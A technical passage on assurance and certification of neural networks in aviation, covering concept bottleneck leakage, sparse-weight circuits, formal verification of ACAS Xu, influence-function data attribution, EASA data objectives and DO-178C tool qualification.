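A tree needs named inputs, which a camera does not provide. A concept bottleneck model adds them in the middle. As *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it, one part of the model predicts a set of concepts from the input, and a second part predicts the output from those concepts:

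concepts = g(image), output = f(concepts)

For a runway camera, the concepts might include "centreline visible" and "surface wet". An engineer can take this list from the requirements before training, which is the step missing from Valentin and colleagues' landing study. If f is small, a reviewer can read it. The part that recognises the concepts is still an ordinary network, but engineers can test it one concept at a time.

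A model loses accuracy if the list leaves out something the task needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting these models to their concepts can substantially degrade performance. Some designs therefore let the second part also use other information from the image. But this bypass defeats the purpose for a certifier, because the output may then depend on something nobody has named.

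Even without a bypass, a concept can carry hidden information, a problem called leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps it predict that a person is male. Leakage is hard to notice because it does not make the model perform worse.

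*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage for each concept as

leakage = max(0, [I(predicted concept, label) − I(true concept, label)] / H(label))

where I is the information that one quantity gives about another, and H is the total uncertainty about the label. Suppose the label is whether the aircraft is left or right of the centreline, each equally likely, and the surface is wet equally often on both sides. On a wet surface, the model sets "surface wet" to 0.8 if the aircraft is on the left and 0.9 if it is on the right. On a dry surface, it uses 0.1 and 0.2. Rounded to yes or no, the concept is always correct. Unrounded, it completely gives away the aircraft's side, so its leakage is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1.

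*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage for four designs, each trained once. The ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and a design that represents each concept with a longer list of numbers scored 0.098. A design that predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts had the lowest score, 0.002. A reviewer should therefore check that the output depends on the concepts before crediting a design for low leakage.

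The "hard" models in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) round every concept to yes or no before the second part uses it. Rounding this way would remove the leak in the runway example. A model could still leak some information by getting a concept wrong when the wrong value helps predict the label. Reviewers can look for this by keeping only concepts that should be irrelevant to the task and checking whether they still predict the label.

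### Training with almost every weight at zero

Another approach is to make the network's weights easier to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each layer to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

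One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes joined by nine nonzero weights. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later component uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the quoted text, where the model outputs the matching mark.

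This is very close to a code-level trace, because a reviewer can follow a one-sentence requirement to nine weights. The trace from weights back to requirements is weaker, because the circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network and this task uses only nine of them. The other 32 have no stated requirement. Gao and colleagues also found that some of the nodes respond to other things in ordinary code.

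Studying a second circuit revealed a fault in the model. The model decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A tester could have found this fault without examining the circuit, but the circuit showed which inputs to try.

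Gao and colleagues needed roughly one researcher-day to interpret each circuit they studied closely. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both in training and in use, and the method becomes difficult beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. These limits rule it out for the largest language models. It might be practical for an avionics network with a few thousand weights, but the evidence from Gao and colleagues comes only from language models.

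A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, unlike the weights of an ordinary model. It also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 99.9% of the weights would count as interpretable without any analysis of the network, so a certifier should ask what share of the nonzero weights can be explained.

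### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal part gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looks up the advisory in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

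Earlier certification work on the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these cannot rule out a bad output between the tested points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of the networks for every input in a region. The gear-warning neuron shows the idea:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

Suppose x₁ is 0, meaning the gear is down, and x₂ and x₃ can take any value from 0 to 1. The sum cannot exceed 0 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the warning stays silent for all of these infinitely many inputs. With the wrong bias of −1, the sum reaches 1 when x₂ = x₃ = 1, which is a counterexample.

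Larger networks are harder to verify because each ReLU has two cases, so 300 neurons give up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. It starts with values that may break some ReLU rules, repairs them step by step, and considers a neuron's two cases separately only when repeated repairs fail. If it eliminates every possibility, it has proved the property.

| Property | Networks | Result |
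|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower aircraft: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples |
| Aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | All proved |
| Aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
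| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample |
| Three other properties | 1 for each | All proved |

Checking the first property alone took about 110 hours of computing. The counterexample in the second-to-last row was an input on which a network contradicted the table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples to the second property were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the property needed correcting rather than the networks. Katz and colleagues also warn that Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic, so its proofs are not completely guaranteed.

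### Why a proved property is not a trace link

The first use of traceability is to show that a requirement is implemented, and a proof of this kind is much stronger evidence of that than a set of tests. But the proof applies to the network as a whole and does not show which weights implement the property. Another network with completely different weights could satisfy the same property.

The proof also covers only the stated property, so a network could satisfy all ten of these properties and still give bad advice in a situation that none of them describes. That would be an unintended function, and a list of properties can exclude it only if together they specify the right output for every input.

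Correct advice at one moment also does not guarantee a safe encounter, because each turn changes the situation the system must respond to next. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyses the networks together with the aircraft's motion and concludes that the compression is unsafe.

ACAS Xu is unusual because of its table. If that table is the specification, a system that agrees with it everywhere cannot give unintended advice, whatever its weights. Similarly, if the gear-warning specification covered all 16 combinations of the three conditions and the maintenance flag, checking every combination would expose the silenced warning, even with its cause spread over thousands of weights.

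The safety nets that Christensen and colleagues study rely on this. The first version stored the table's entries for every range of conditions, or box, in which a proof of the network's behaviour failed. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* takes argument patterns for the coming industry standard and applies them to ACAS Xu.

Even if the network matches the table perfectly, engineers must separately show that the table achieves the intended function, which Pagetti (2023) describes as keeping the other aircraft out of a protected zone. They do the same when they refine any high-level requirement.

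A complete table may also make the network unnecessary. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, store the tables as graphs of yes-or-no tests that preserve every answer exactly. The main reason for using networks was to save memory, so an applicant with a complete table should compare a network with exact compression before choosing one.

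### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The 2025 competition had eight teams (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample.

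| Problem set | Weights and biases | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Aircraft taxiing, with an image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

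Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within a limit of about two minutes each, though they ran on far better hardware than Reluplex had in 2017. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty, because some problems for the large classifier change only one pixel, while the much smaller transformers contain operations that are harder to bound. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result needs confirmation, because ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere and the transformer problem set has almost no cases with known counterexamples, which would expose a faulty tool.

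For images, the properties themselves are the bigger limitation. In the transformer problems, the property to prove is that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 1/255, about one step of brightness. Such a proof covers only images that look almost identical to the original. It cannot show that a network finds every runway, because nobody can define "every image of a runway" as a range of pixel values.

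In the taxiing problems, a second network attached to the first avoids this by generating the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for other variations in the scene. The verifier can then cover a range of positions instead of a range of pixels. But the result applies only to images the generator can produce, so an applicant would also have to show that those images represent what the real camera sees.

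Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include classifiers trained to resist small changes to photographs. The standard version classified 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly when trained for changes of 2/255, but only 57.2% when trained for 8/255. α,β-CROWN could also prove that the answer was correct and stable for 66.0% and 35.5% of the images, respectively.

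The competition's new specification format can describe properties that involve more than one network. After retraining, an applicant could use it to prove that the new network's output stays within a set distance of the old one's over a given range of inputs. That would help show where a change has its effect, which is the fourth use of traceability, though again only for behaviour.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

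Verifiers usually don't use an explanation of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) ask whether such an explanation can make a proof shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. A computer can check all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of them.

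The aim is to prove a lower bound on this accuracy with less computation than running the model on every input. Without understanding the model, one can either run every input, which gives the exact accuracy but a very long proof, or claim only that the accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no work. An explanation of the model is valuable if it permits a short proof of a bound close to the true accuracy.

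Gross and colleagues found that the models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one smaller, then copy the number that gets the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. They used facts like these to avoid checking most of the inputs individually. Wherever the explanation left something out, they had to assume in the proof that the missing part had the worst possible effect.

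| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy (average) | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Use the model's overall structure | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Simplify the attention step furthest | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The last column counts the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour fully. For the first proof, this is 64 output scores for each of 2²⁴ inputs. The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and lowers the accuracy bound by less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs lower it far more because their simplifications leave out some of what the models do. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was generally closer to the true accuracy when the simplified account of attention fitted the model better.

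A reviewer could use this method to grade an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that it works for any causal account of a model's mechanism, however researchers obtained the account. The method also lowers the bound when an account is missing a part, whereas the usual circuit tests can give a perfect score to an account that misses a function the test inputs never trigger.

However, a 95.31% bound still allows errors on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, although the model gets only about 13,000 wrong. Checking every input is better for this task. The method would be most useful for networks with too many inputs to check, but small unexplained errors become a serious problem in those networks. Suppose 100 parts of a network each add an error of up to 1 centimetre to a distance estimate. If the errors are unrelated, they will mostly cancel and leave about 10 centimetres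 or less. A proof has to allow for a full metre unless someone can explain why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues found that such worst cases could make a bound worthless even in their one-layer models.

### Whether AI has made these proofs cheaper

AI systems now write machine-checked proofs in mathematics, but there is little evidence yet that they have made proofs about neural networks easier to produce. The closest example is Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It came second in the 2026 competition. In the main track it solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect answers for it.

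This suggests that AI has made good verifiers easier to build. It does not show that each proof takes fewer resources, or that AI can supply the missing specification for a camera network. The competition does not yet require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, though its organisers describe this as a longer-term goal. Until it does, a certifier who accepts a "proved" result is relying on the verifier's code to be correct.

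## Tracing behaviour to training data and to the declared operating conditions

Developers can document where every training example came from and which requirement it serves, but this record does not show what a network learned from the example. Other methods estimate which examples caused a given output. The best of these have become much more accurate since 2025, but they require a lot of computation and trace outputs only to examples, not to requirements.

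Aravantinos and Diehl proposed replacing low-level requirements with the training data, which would make the data the natural end point of a trace. EASA also treats the data as part of the design, because a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" that produced it.

Tracing behaviour to training data can mean data lineage or training-data attribution. Data lineage is the record of an example's origin, its processing and the requirement it serves. Training-data attribution is an estimate of how a model's output would change if developers removed or reweighted particular training examples. A developer can complete the lineage before training starts, but attribution needs a trained network.

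### From operating conditions to the ODD

In Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, EASA distinguishes the operational domain (OD), which sets the operating conditions for the whole system, from the operational design domain (ODD), which sets them in more detail for the learned component. (Car makers use "ODD" for the whole system.) Under objective DA-03, the applicant defines the ODD's parameters and traces them to the matching parameters of the OD. Some ODD parameters have no match, such as blur from a vibrating camera, which can affect a network but may not appear in the description of the aircraft's operations.

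The OD and ODD can also differ in their ranges. Paul and colleagues' runway network was much less accurate at night than in the other conditions. If a display based on the network has to work at night, the OD includes night. But EASA allows the applicant to limit the ODD to conditions in which the network performs well enough, so the ODD may exclude night. The trace then shows the difference, and the applicant has to state what the system does at night.

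EASA does not prescribe a method for writing these documents. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), 2026) proposes a five-step method. The last column below applies the steps to an invented runway display.

| Step | What the developer produces | EASA objectives | Runway display |
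|---|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations | Users, their tasks and step-by-step scenarios, including some outside the intended conditions | CO-01, CO-02, CO-04 | A pilot lines up at dusk and reads the distance from the centreline |
| Operational domain | A table of conditions for the whole system | CO-04 | Paved runways, by day and by night |
| Functional decomposition | A list of functions, showing which ones use AI | CO-06 | A network estimates the distance and conventional code displays it |
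| ODD | Ranges and distributions of the learned component's operating parameters | DA-03 | Sun 5° to 60° above the horizon, blur below a stated limit |
| Architecture | Choice of input features to suit the ODD | None directly | A camera image of 128 pixels |

Each step uses the results of earlier ones, so a reviewer can trace a limit, such as the requirement that the sun be 5° above the horizon, back to a scenario. Werner and colleagues applied the framework to PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its data. The resulting ODD was more detailed than others written for the same use. The added detail gives a reviewer more to check but does not prove that the ODD is complete. Werner and colleagues also warn that the framework meets only some of EASA's objectives and cannot support a full assurance case by itself.

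Collision avoidance suits this kind of tracing because quantities such as distance and speed can be both ODD parameters and inputs to the network. In a camera system, the height of the sun affects most pixels, but no single input represents it.

### From the ODD to a single image

Under DA-04, the applicant writes data quality requirements. They cover the data's origin, accuracy, labelling, completeness and protection against corruption, and how independent the data sets are from each other. The applicant must also be able to trace the data from their origin through every processing operation. With invented identifiers, part of the record for the runway display might look like this:

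```
OD-4         Operate on paved runways by day and by night.
ODD-4.2      Sun 5° to 60° above the horizon.
DQR-31       At least 500 images for each 5° band of sun height.
IMG-081722   Sun at 12°. Source: simulator run 44.
             Label checked by a second person.
             Shrunk to 128 pixels by script version 3.
             Used for training.
```

A reviewer can follow this chain in both directions, as with the gear warning. Under DM-07, on data verification, EASA expects an unambiguous link from each data set to its source, including any intermediate versions. The applicant is also expected to show that each operation is reproducible. If engineers find that script version 3 mirrored some images without changing their labels, they can list those images, correct them and retrain. When data come from an outside supplier, the applicant may start the trace at a later stage but must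 explain how the data were managed before that point.

Some declared operating conditions have no parent requirement. For example, engineers might add a limit on blur only because the network failed on blurred images. This limit is a derived requirement, and under DA-08 the applicant must pass it to the people responsible for the system and its safety assessment, who may know that the camera shakes badly on rough taxiways. Under DA-09, the applicant documents that the derived requirement is valid and how it affects the system's requirements and safety assessment. These two objectives keep an important part of conventional traceability.

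Under DM-06, the applicant divides the data into training, validation and test sets. For safety-related applications, EASA expects the test set to share no data point with the other two. An applicant could meet this expectation and still train on one frame of a video and test on the next, which may look almost identical, so a reviewer should ask whether the data were divided by frame or by flight. EASA also prefers real-world test data, with synthetic data as a supplement, whereas Paul and colleagues used simulated images.

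### Looking for gaps in the data

DM-07 also covers completeness. One method EASA suggests is to split each operating parameter into intervals, which divides the ODD into boxes, and count the examples in each box. With three parameters and ten intervals each, there are 1,000 boxes, and Paul and colleagues' 179,327 training images would average about 179 per box. With six parameters, there are a million boxes, and at least 82% would be empty even if every image fell in a different box.

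An empty box shows exactly which combination of conditions the data lack. The applicant can then collect more images, justify the gap or narrow the ODD. But which boxes are empty depends on which parameters the applicant chose and how finely they divided them. EASA concedes that nobody can codify every possible background in an image. It concludes from MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning, that assessing completeness requires several methods, case-by-case assessment and, usually, extensive expert judgement.

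Data lineage cannot show whether a network has learned to find the runway by the hangar's shadow. The network could learn this even if every image of the hangar had a known source, a correct label and a valid data requirement, such as one for clear days at that airport. A maintenance flag in the gear-warning code would have no requirement above it. Each of these images does have one, so tracing them would not reveal that no requirement covers the network's use of the shadow.

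### The influence function

The most direct way to attribute a trained network's behaviour to a training example is to remove the example, retrain and compare the outputs, but this takes one training run per example. Even if a small network took only a minute to train, removing 179,327 images one at a time would take about 125 days.

An influence function estimates the result without retraining. The idea comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, recount. For a model trained on n examples, the estimated effect of removing example z is

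change in output ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the trained weights, f is the output of interest and L(z, θ) is the model's error on example z. Each ∇ is a gradient, as in a gradient map, but with respect to the weights instead of the pixels. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training error curves around the trained weights. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the gradient of the error on z, uses H to calculate how far the weights would move if z were removed from training, and converts that movement into a change in the output. The factor 1/n appears because each example contributes 1/n of the average error (*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, 2026).

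The simplest possible model is a single number θ fitted to the data 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20. If the error on an example x is ½(x − θ)², the best fit is the mean, 8. To estimate the effect of removing 20:

- The gradient of the error on 20 is θ − x = 8 − 20 = −12.
- The error curve for each example has a second derivative of 1, so H = 1.
- The output is θ itself, so ∇f = 1.

change ≈ (1/5) × 1 × 1 × (−12) = −2.4

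The formula therefore predicts a new mean of 5.6, but the true mean of 2, 4, 6 and 8 is 5. The estimated change of 2.4 is too small because the formula treats the removal as a tiny change in weighting and does not account for each remaining example's share growing from a fifth to a quarter. In this model the true change is n/(n − 1) times the estimate, which here gives 2.4 × 5/4 = 3. With 1,000 examples, the correction would be only 0.1%.

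Removing several examples at once causes a different problem, because an example with no influence alone can matter in combination with others. The estimate of zero influence for 8 is correct, since the mean of 2, 4, 6 and 20 is still 8. Adding the separate estimates for 8 and 20 again gives a predicted mean of 5.6, but the true mean of 2, 4 and 6 is 4. Once 20 is gone, removing 8 lowers the mean from 5 to 4.

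### How accuracy has changed

The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, where the error rises in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate this assumption. H can also be too large to compute with. It has about 5 million entries for Paul and colleagues' network, which a computer can handle easily, but a trillion for a network with a million weights. Methods for large networks therefore approximate H or leave it out.

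Basu and colleagues reported in 2021 that influence functions are fragile in deep networks. The 2023 method TRAK made attribution practical for larger models by compressing the gradients. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) found that TRAK and another leading method were still poor at predicting the effects of removing training data.

The test removes a random part of the training data, retrains the network and compares the actual change in an output with the predicted change. Repeating this for many random subsets gives a rank correlation, which is 1 if the method puts the subsets in the right order and about 0 if its predictions are no better than chance. With 1% of a small image classifier's training data removed, the earlier methods scored 0.25 and MAGIC scored 0.96. For a language model with about two billion weights, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than chance.

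MAGIC computes the exact influence function without assuming that training has reached a minimum. It goes back through the training run step by step, calculates how a small change in each example's weighting would have affected the final output through that step, and adds up the contributions. Using the influence function to predict the effect of removing examples is still an approximation. The order of the data and the starting weights must stay fixed, so the result applies to the specific network that will fly, as a certifier needs, rather than to the average of many possible networks.

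Each output needs its own backward run, which takes three to five times as long as training. For the image classifier, each run took about 15 minutes on one high-end processor, so explaining 500 outputs would take about 125 hours. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of runs by measuring combinations of outputs. The table gives their scores for 500 outputs. The language model had 92 million weights, and they traced only its final stage of training.

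| Method | Backward runs | Image classifier, 1% of data removed | Image classifier, 5% removed | Language model, 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 |
| SPELL, the cheaper method | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

High accuracy therefore still requires roughly one run per output. This is practical for investigating a few serious errors but not for explaining every output of a camera network.

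The scores also come from random removals, whereas a certifier is more likely to ask about all the images from one airport or all those with a wet runway. Such images resemble each other, and the example with 8 and 20 shows why their separate influences may not add up to the influence of the group. An applicant who wants to rely on a prediction about such a group should test the method on similar groups.

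### Which question the score answers

Even exact influence scores can rank training examples differently. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a simple clothing-image classifier for which they could accurately calculate the effects of changes to the training data. The ranking changed when they measured a different aspect of the output, and also when they gave an example more weight instead of removing it. They conclude that an influence score has no definite meaning until someone specifies the behaviour, the change to the data and the way the model is retrained.

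In the five-number example, removing 20 changes the prediction from 8 to 5. That cuts the squared error from 9 to 0 if the right answer for a new case is 5, but raises it from 0 to 9 if the right answer is 8. An applicant who calls an image harmful therefore has to say which output it harms.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the training examples that attribution methods score highly contain what the model has learned. They chose a grammatical pattern, such as the agreement in "The boy hurt himself", and trained one language model with the sentences that contain it and another without them. They kept the cases that only the first model got right and checked whether three attribution methods gave high scores to the sentences removed from the second model's training data. They did the same for facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. On average, the high-scoring examples were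 relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that a standard keyword search beats gradient-based attribution on some language benchmarks and loses on others. For a camera network, the applicant should compare the attribution results with a plain search for similar-looking images and explain what the extra computation adds.

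### What a certifier can use

Attribution can help engineers find wrong labels. In the five numbers, 20 has twice the influence of any other value, so an engineer would check it first and might discover that someone had typed 20 instead of 2. Ranking 179,327 images by influence could reduce the review to a few hundred. Li and colleagues found that how well attribution detects wrong labels depends heavily on which behaviour the score measures.

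However, the formula gives a typing error and a rare but correct measurement the same score. The most influential images might be the only ones of a snow-covered runway, and deleting them would make the network worse in snow. EASA lists the removal of supposed outliers among the sources of error in data. Someone has to look at each image, and lineage helps by tracing it to the original recording and the person who labelled it.

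Missing data are harder to find, because an absent example has no score. An engineer might notice that the images with the most influence on a night-time error all show daylight, and suspect that the training set has too few night scenes. Counting the images in the relevant boxes of the ODD could confirm this, probably with less work than attribution. Attribution would be more useful if those boxes contained many images and the network still relied on the wrong ones.

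Engineers can also use attribution to predict the effect of changing the data, which is part of the fourth use of traceability. If they plan to remove a faulty batch of images, they can estimate which outputs will change most and prepare tests for them. These predictions can be poor for large models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the real effects of changing the data.

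For a network as small as Paul and colleagues', the best evidence comes from changing the training data and retraining. Testing ten suspect batches takes ten retrained networks, or perhaps a few times that many to allow for the randomness of training. The applicant can use attribution to choose the batches and the retrained networks to check that choice, but must still verify whichever network goes into service.

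Some developers design models so that a source of data can be removed without retraining. They can train several networks on different parts of the data, then drop those trained on that source. This leaves fewer networks than retraining without the source would. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) sets out conditions under which the result exactly matches that of retraining, but for models that generate images, not for networks that interpret them.

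### Why an example is not a requirement

A requirement states what the system must do in every case it covers. A labelled training image gives the right answer for only one case, and training does not guarantee that the network will reproduce it. Someone who traced an error to 200 training images would know which data to inspect, but would still have to work out what the network learned from them and whether that behaviour was required.

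One training image can also serve several data requirements. A picture of a wet runway at dusk may count towards those for rain, low light and that particular airport. If the image strongly influences an output, the output can be traced to all three requirements, but the influence score does not show which condition mattered. An engineer would need to make controlled changes to the scene to find out.

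Many behaviours cannot be traced to an identifiable set of training examples. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed an unusual kind of English phrase, such as "a beautiful five days", from a language model's training data. The model still learned to handle such phrases from related ones that remained. Similarly, engineers could delete every image of the hangar and still get a network with the unintended function of following straight dark edges, learned from fences, other buildings and the runway. Each of those remaining images would have a valid data requirement and perhaps a negligible influence score.

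## Qualifying the tools that produce interpretability evidence

Heat maps, feature lists, influence scores and proofs come from software, and a fault in that software can make them wrong. Tool qualification is evidence that people can rely on a tool when its output replaces or reduces a required check. Under the aviation rules, a tool that finds and labels features in a level C network would usually need only the lowest qualification level. Even that level would be hard to achieve, because nobody has a list of the features the tool should have found.

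### When a tool needs qualification

Developers of airborne software use section 12.2 of DO-178C to work out whether a tool needs qualification, and DO-330 (ED-215 in Europe) to find out what qualification involves. The FAA's *AC 20-115D*, the circular that recognises DO-178C, also refers them to section 12.2.

Whether a tool needs qualification depends on how developers use its output. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informal paper from the standards' user group, explains that a tool needs no qualification if developers do not use it to meet an objective, or if they verify its output independently. Projects usually leave their compiler unqualified, for example, because they test the program it produces. For a checking tool, the independent verification has to cover the check that the tool replaces. If a tool reports that a program has no dead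 code, someone would have to look for dead code in the program, not just proofread the report.

In all other cases the tool needs qualification. DO-178C has five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. Developers determine a tool's level from the software's assurance level and which of three criteria the tool meets.

| Criterion | What could go wrong | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
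| 1 | The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | The tool could miss an error, and developers also use its result to drop or reduce some other check | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | The tool could miss an error, but developers claim credit only for the check it performs | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

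Rapita Systems, a supplier of test tools, lists the levels for criteria 1 and 2, and *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) gives the level for criterion 3. Pothon's example of criterion 3 is a program that checks source code against a coding standard. Criterion 2 would apply if a tool proved that code never divides by zero and the developer then dropped the tests for that fault. DO-178C relies on several successive checks, and dropping those tests removes one that might have caught the tool's mistakes.

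According to the Forum, a TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14. TQL-5 requires no evidence of how the maker built the tool. The user writes tool operational requirements, which state what the tool must do for the project, and reviews whether they are complete enough for the credit claimed. The user then tests the tool in the environment where it will run and analyses its known problems. TQL-4 also requires a description of everything the tool does and verification that the tool matches it.

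### Tool confidence in cars

ISO 26262 combines two ratings into a tool confidence level (TCL). Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction could not affect safety, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection, as Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* describes it, is TD1 if developers have high confidence that they would prevent or notice a wrong output, TD2 if they have medium confidence, and TD3 in all other cases. itemis' *Tool qualification* gives the combinations:

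| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool needs no qualification, and a TCL3 tool needs the most rigorous qualification. The name "tool confidence level" is slightly misleading, because the level describes how much confidence the tool's use requires, not how much confidence in the tool has been shown to be justified. The ASIL of the vehicle function does not change the TCL, but it affects which of four qualification methods the standard recommends.

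In both industries, a tool is qualified for a particular use. Pothon notes that a tool is qualified only for a specific airborne system, and Bagnara, in *The Qualification of Software Tools*, ties the TCL to a given use case, tool chain and operating environment. A supplier's statement that its interpretability tool is "qualified" therefore does little to establish that the tool is qualified for the system being certified.

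### EASA's position on AI-based tools

EASA applied the same principle to AI in its September 2026 paper. An AI-based tool may not need qualification if an approved organisation fully and independently verifies its outputs. If the organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper is a contribution to international discussion and has no legal force.

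It is hard to "fully" verify the output of an interpretability tool. An engineer who checks 50 of 512 feature labels has verified only a sample, and even checking all 512 would not show that the list is complete.

### A feature-labelling tool for a level C display

Suppose an applicant wants to explain the network behind the level C runway display and hopes to avoid the gap in Valentin and colleagues' landing study, where 504 of the 512 directions had no checked meaning. The applicant's tool finds features with dictionary learning, uses a language model to label each feature from the images that activate it most, and then lists the features that match no requirement.

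The tool operational requirements might be:

- Analyse the exact version of the network that will fly, on images that cover every condition in the ODD.
- Give each feature a label that an engineer can test, or report that it has no reliable label.
- Measure how far the distance estimate moves when the feature is removed.
- Report how much of the network's activity the features leave out.
- Stay within a stated rate of wrong labels and a stated rate of missed mechanisms.
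- Record the language model, prompt, settings and random seed for every run.

The tool mislabels a feature if, for example, it applies the label "runway edge" to a feature that responds to any straight dark edge, including the hangar's shadow. An engineer can discover this by rendering scenes that contain the shadow but no runway edge. The tool misses a mechanism if the network uses the shadow but nothing in the list corresponds to it. This error matters most for showing that every mechanism has a requirement, but it leaves the engineer with no entry to test.

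The qualification level depends on how the applicant uses the tool:

| Use | Criterion | Level for a level C component |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest tests for engineers to run | None, as the applicant claims no credit | No qualification |
| Replace the engineers' own review of the features | 3 | TQL-5 |
| Justify fewer tests because no unwanted feature appeared | 2 | TQL-5 |
| Delete unwanted features from the network, with nobody verifying the result | 1 | TQL-3 |

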